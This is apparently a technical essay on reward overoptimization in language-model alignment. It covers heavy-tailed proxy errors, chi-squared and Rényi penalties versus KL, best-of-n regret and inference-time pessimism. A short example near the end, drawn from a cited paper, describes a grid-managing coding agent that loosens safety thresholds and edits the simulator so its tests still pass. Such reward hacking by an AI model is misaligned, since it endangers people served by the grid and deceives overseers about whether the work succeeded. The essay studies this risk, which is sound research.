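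Independence is a strong assumption, but errors that merely average zero at every level of true reward are not enough. In one of their examples, true reward has a standard normal distribution. The proxy makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on responses with true reward between −1 and 1, and no errors on the rest. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from large positive errors on mediocre responses. However strictly someone selects for proxy reward, average true reward can't end up above 1.

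Keeping only responses above a proxy threshold, as a quantilizer does, can also fail to improve true reward. If the proxy's errors are independent of true reward and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the selected responses returns to the reference level as the threshold rises. The quantilizer's bound on expected harm still holds, but at high thresholds the developer accepts more risk for almost no gain in true reward.

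### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normally distributed. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens did too, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

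Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so they also ran an optimizer that searches directly for token sequences with high reward. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, while the chat model averages about −0.33. The chat model's probability of writing that sequence is about 10^−582. Raising that probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the average score by only 0.026, far less than ordinary selection increases it at the same divergence.

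These results suggest that catastrophic Goodhart is less likely with these two reward models, but they are weak evidence about rare disasters. A sample of 16,000 responses will almost certainly contain none that occur once in 10^12 draws. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger optimizer might find larger errors. The scores also measure proxy reward, but a bound on the loss of true reward depends on the tail of true reward.

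Ordinary overoptimization can still occur when a reward model's errors are light-tailed. Gao's group saw gold reward peak and then fall, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward. Kwa and colleagues think the errors most likely depend on true reward, though they can't rule out heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models.

Some rewards are naturally heavy-tailed, such as the profits of a stock-trading agent. Capping them would prevent catastrophic Goodhart, but the agent would then receive no extra penalty for losses beyond the cap.

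### Measures that count rare changes more heavily

Other measures of distance do reflect the billion-fold increase. The chi-squared divergence is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of one plus the chi-squared divergence.

| Measure | Disaster raised from 10^−12 to 0.1% | Best-of-4, at most |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.02 | 0.64 |
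| Rényi divergence, order 2 (nats) | 13.8 | 0.83 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1,000,000 | 1.29 |
| Largest density ratio | 1,000,000,000 | 4 |

By KL divergence, the disastrous policy is much closer to the reference policy than best-of-4 is. All the other measures reverse the order.

The chi-squared divergence limits the change in the average of any cost c with a finite standard deviation under the reference policy:

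|E_π[c] − E_ρ[c]| ≤ SD_ρ(c) · √χ².

The difference on the left is the average of (density ratio − 1) times (c − average c) under the reference policy, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the right-hand side. In the disaster example, the cost has a standard deviation of 1 and √χ² is 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 points, equal to the actual loss. For best-of-4, this bound is 1.13 points, while the limit on the density ratio gives a bound of four millionths of a point. A cap on the density ratio therefore gives a much tighter bound for rare disasters, and it doesn't require the cost to have a finite standard deviation.

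*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives bounds for rewards whose tails shrink like e^(−x^θ). The exponent θ is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for an exponential one, and values below 1 give heavy tails. The paper illustrates the problem with heavy tails using a selector that picks the largest of n draws with probability c/ln n and otherwise picks a random one. A policy that chose its responses this way would have a KL divergence of at most c, because the KL divergence of best-of-n never exceeds ln n. But with θ = 1/2, the largest draw grows like (ln n)², so the average reward grows like c · ln n, without limit.

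A budget for a Rényi divergence of order above 1 rules this out. The paper proves that the average reward gain is then at most A(budget + B)^(1/θ) + C, where A, B and C are constants. The same theorem limits the loss of true reward if losses have tails of this kind, but it doesn't cover power-law tails such as the 1/t³ example. The limit is loose for small budgets, since it stays well above zero even when the budget is zero and the policy can't change. For best-of-n under the same assumptions, the reward gain grows no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ).

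To test the idea, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a smaller reward model, the proxy, and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made the proxy's tails heavy by raising each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. Gold reward rose with divergence and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but usually rose and leveled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

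The comparison may make the Rényi penalties look better than they are. All runs used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the Rényi penalties restrained the policy at least as strongly as the KL penalty did. The transformation also preserves the ranking of responses, so it would not have affected best-of-n.

### What a flawed proxy costs best-of-n

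*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much true reward best-of-n loses when the proxy is wrong. It measures the proxy's error by ε², the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's responses. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the average squared error on best-of-n's responses is at most n·ε², and the average error is at most ε√n. With ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for best-of-4 and 0.4 for best-of-64. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit is uninformative once n reaches 400, because it is then at least 1, the largest error possible.

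Their main result concerns regret, the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of a comparison policy's. Let C be the comparison policy's average density ratio over its own responses, which equals one plus its chi-squared divergence. Huang and colleagues call this coverage, and a low C means that the reference policy already gives the comparison policy's responses fairly often. Up to constant factors, the regret of best-of-n is at most

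R · C · ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n,

where R is the maximum reward. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a response that the proxy badly overrates.

At the best n, this limit is proportional to ε^(2/3), apart from logarithms and the other quantities. No method can guarantee a regret below ε√C/4. When ε = 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large as ε. Best-of-n cannot close this gap, since for every n there are cases with low C in which its regret is roughly ε^(2/3) or more.

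Best-of-n is nearly optimal when the comparison policy's largest density ratio is close to its average ratio. Pass/fail tasks meet this condition because the ideal policy makes every passing response more likely by the same factor.

As an alternative, Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. Its target policy multiplies the probability of each response by

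max(0, (r − λ)/β),

where r is the proxy reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method estimates λ from a batch of samples, then accepts or rejects samples at random so that the accepted response approximately follows the target. The weight grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as likely under the target policy, whereas a KL penalty with the same β allows up to e^10, or about 22,000.

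With a well-chosen β and enough samples, the regret is at most a constant times ε√C, the best any method can guarantee. More samples can't push performance below the guaranteed level, so the developer no longer has to stop at the right n. But the best β depends on ε and C, which the developer usually doesn't know.

The experiments used mathematics and multiple-choice questions, four reward models, and up to 8,192 responses. On grade-school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered a Phi-3-Mini model's accuracy by 5.6% relative to its starting level, while pessimism raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy slightly more than pessimism did, by 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison used the best β for pessimism but a fixed n for best-of-n. All the tasks were also pass/fail,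 and the theory predicts little advantage for pessimism on such tasks.

Soft best-of-n, which picks among the n draws at random with a preference for high rewards, is another way to rely less on a flawed proxy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes the regret and KL divergence of both soft and ordinary best-of-n when the proxy is wrong. The limit of ε√n holds for soft best-of-n at any temperature, since the method still returns one of n draws, and a higher temperature lowers the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, soft best-of-64 at a temperature of 0.5 can make a response at most 6.7 times as likely as it is in a single draw, which reduces the limit on the average error from 8ε to 2.6ε. Soft best-of-n also favors high-reward responses less strongly than ordinary best-of-n, so it gives up some reward when the proxy is right.

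### Could a better proxy make the limit unnecessary?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that designers would need an impractical amount of information to specify a safe reward for a sufficiently capable agent. The paper's agent knows its environment and chooses whatever leads to the outcome with the highest proxy reward. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to do either.

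They call performance catastrophic if average true reward falls below a chosen threshold s. Let v be a slightly raised estimate of the average true reward from optimizing an arbitrary, unrelated goal. Let a be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) · KL(s ‖ v)

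bits of information about the true reward, where KL(s ‖ v) is the divergence, in bits, between coin flips with success probabilities s and v. With s = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a = 10^−6, the minimum is 2.3 million bits. A human comparison of two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the designers would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. The factor 1/a arises because the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the proxy has to identify many safe ones.

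The theorem assumes that knowing the true reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, and reward models are useful because they generalize. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal rewards and argue that a group may be as hard to attain as a single outcome. That seems doubtful for broad groups. If "the grid keeps running normally" is one group and a capable agent can almost always achieve it, a is close to 1 and the minimum in the example drops to a few bits.

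They also prove that a KL penalty can help. For any positive amount of information about the true reward, some proxy and some penalty strength give better average results than the best policy chosen without any. This requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others. A designer can't tell from the theorem which strength is safe.

In this model, a small KL divergence prevents a large average loss because the model assumes that true reward always lies between −1 and 1. A policy within K nats of the starting distribution can lose at most √(2K) in average true reward, or 0.2 at 0.02 nats. This assumption excludes the disaster example, in which the loss was enormous compared with the ordinary variation in reward.

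### The case for relying on KL anyway

Training may never find the worst policy within a KL budget. If a response has a probability of 10^−12, a run that samples ten million responses has about one chance in 100,000 of including it, and training can't directly reward a response that never appears. The curves from Gao's group also show that KL divergence has predicted gold reward well within a single training method. Those curves describe the policies that training actually produced, which is often what a developer wants to know.

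Kwa and colleagues accept part of this defence. Their low-divergence policies are just one of many families of policies that score highly, and they think ordinary training with a fixed penalty coefficient would more likely increase both reward and divergence. They are less optimistic about a fixed KL budget. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy's errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once the exploits bring in most of the proxy reward, the policy loses little proxy reward by letting ordinary quality fall, and it can use the divergence this frees up for more extreme exploits. They expect true reward to end up near the reference level, though they support this with a toy model, not an experiment.

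Training can also reach rare behavior gradually. The policy uses the same weights for all responses, so rewarding a mild exploit can make a more extreme one likely enough to appear in later samples. A method that searches directly for high-scoring responses can find them without sampling them from the policy first. Kwa and colleagues used an optimizer that found a sequence the chat model would write with a probability of about 10^−582, far too low for ordinary sampling to produce it in practice.
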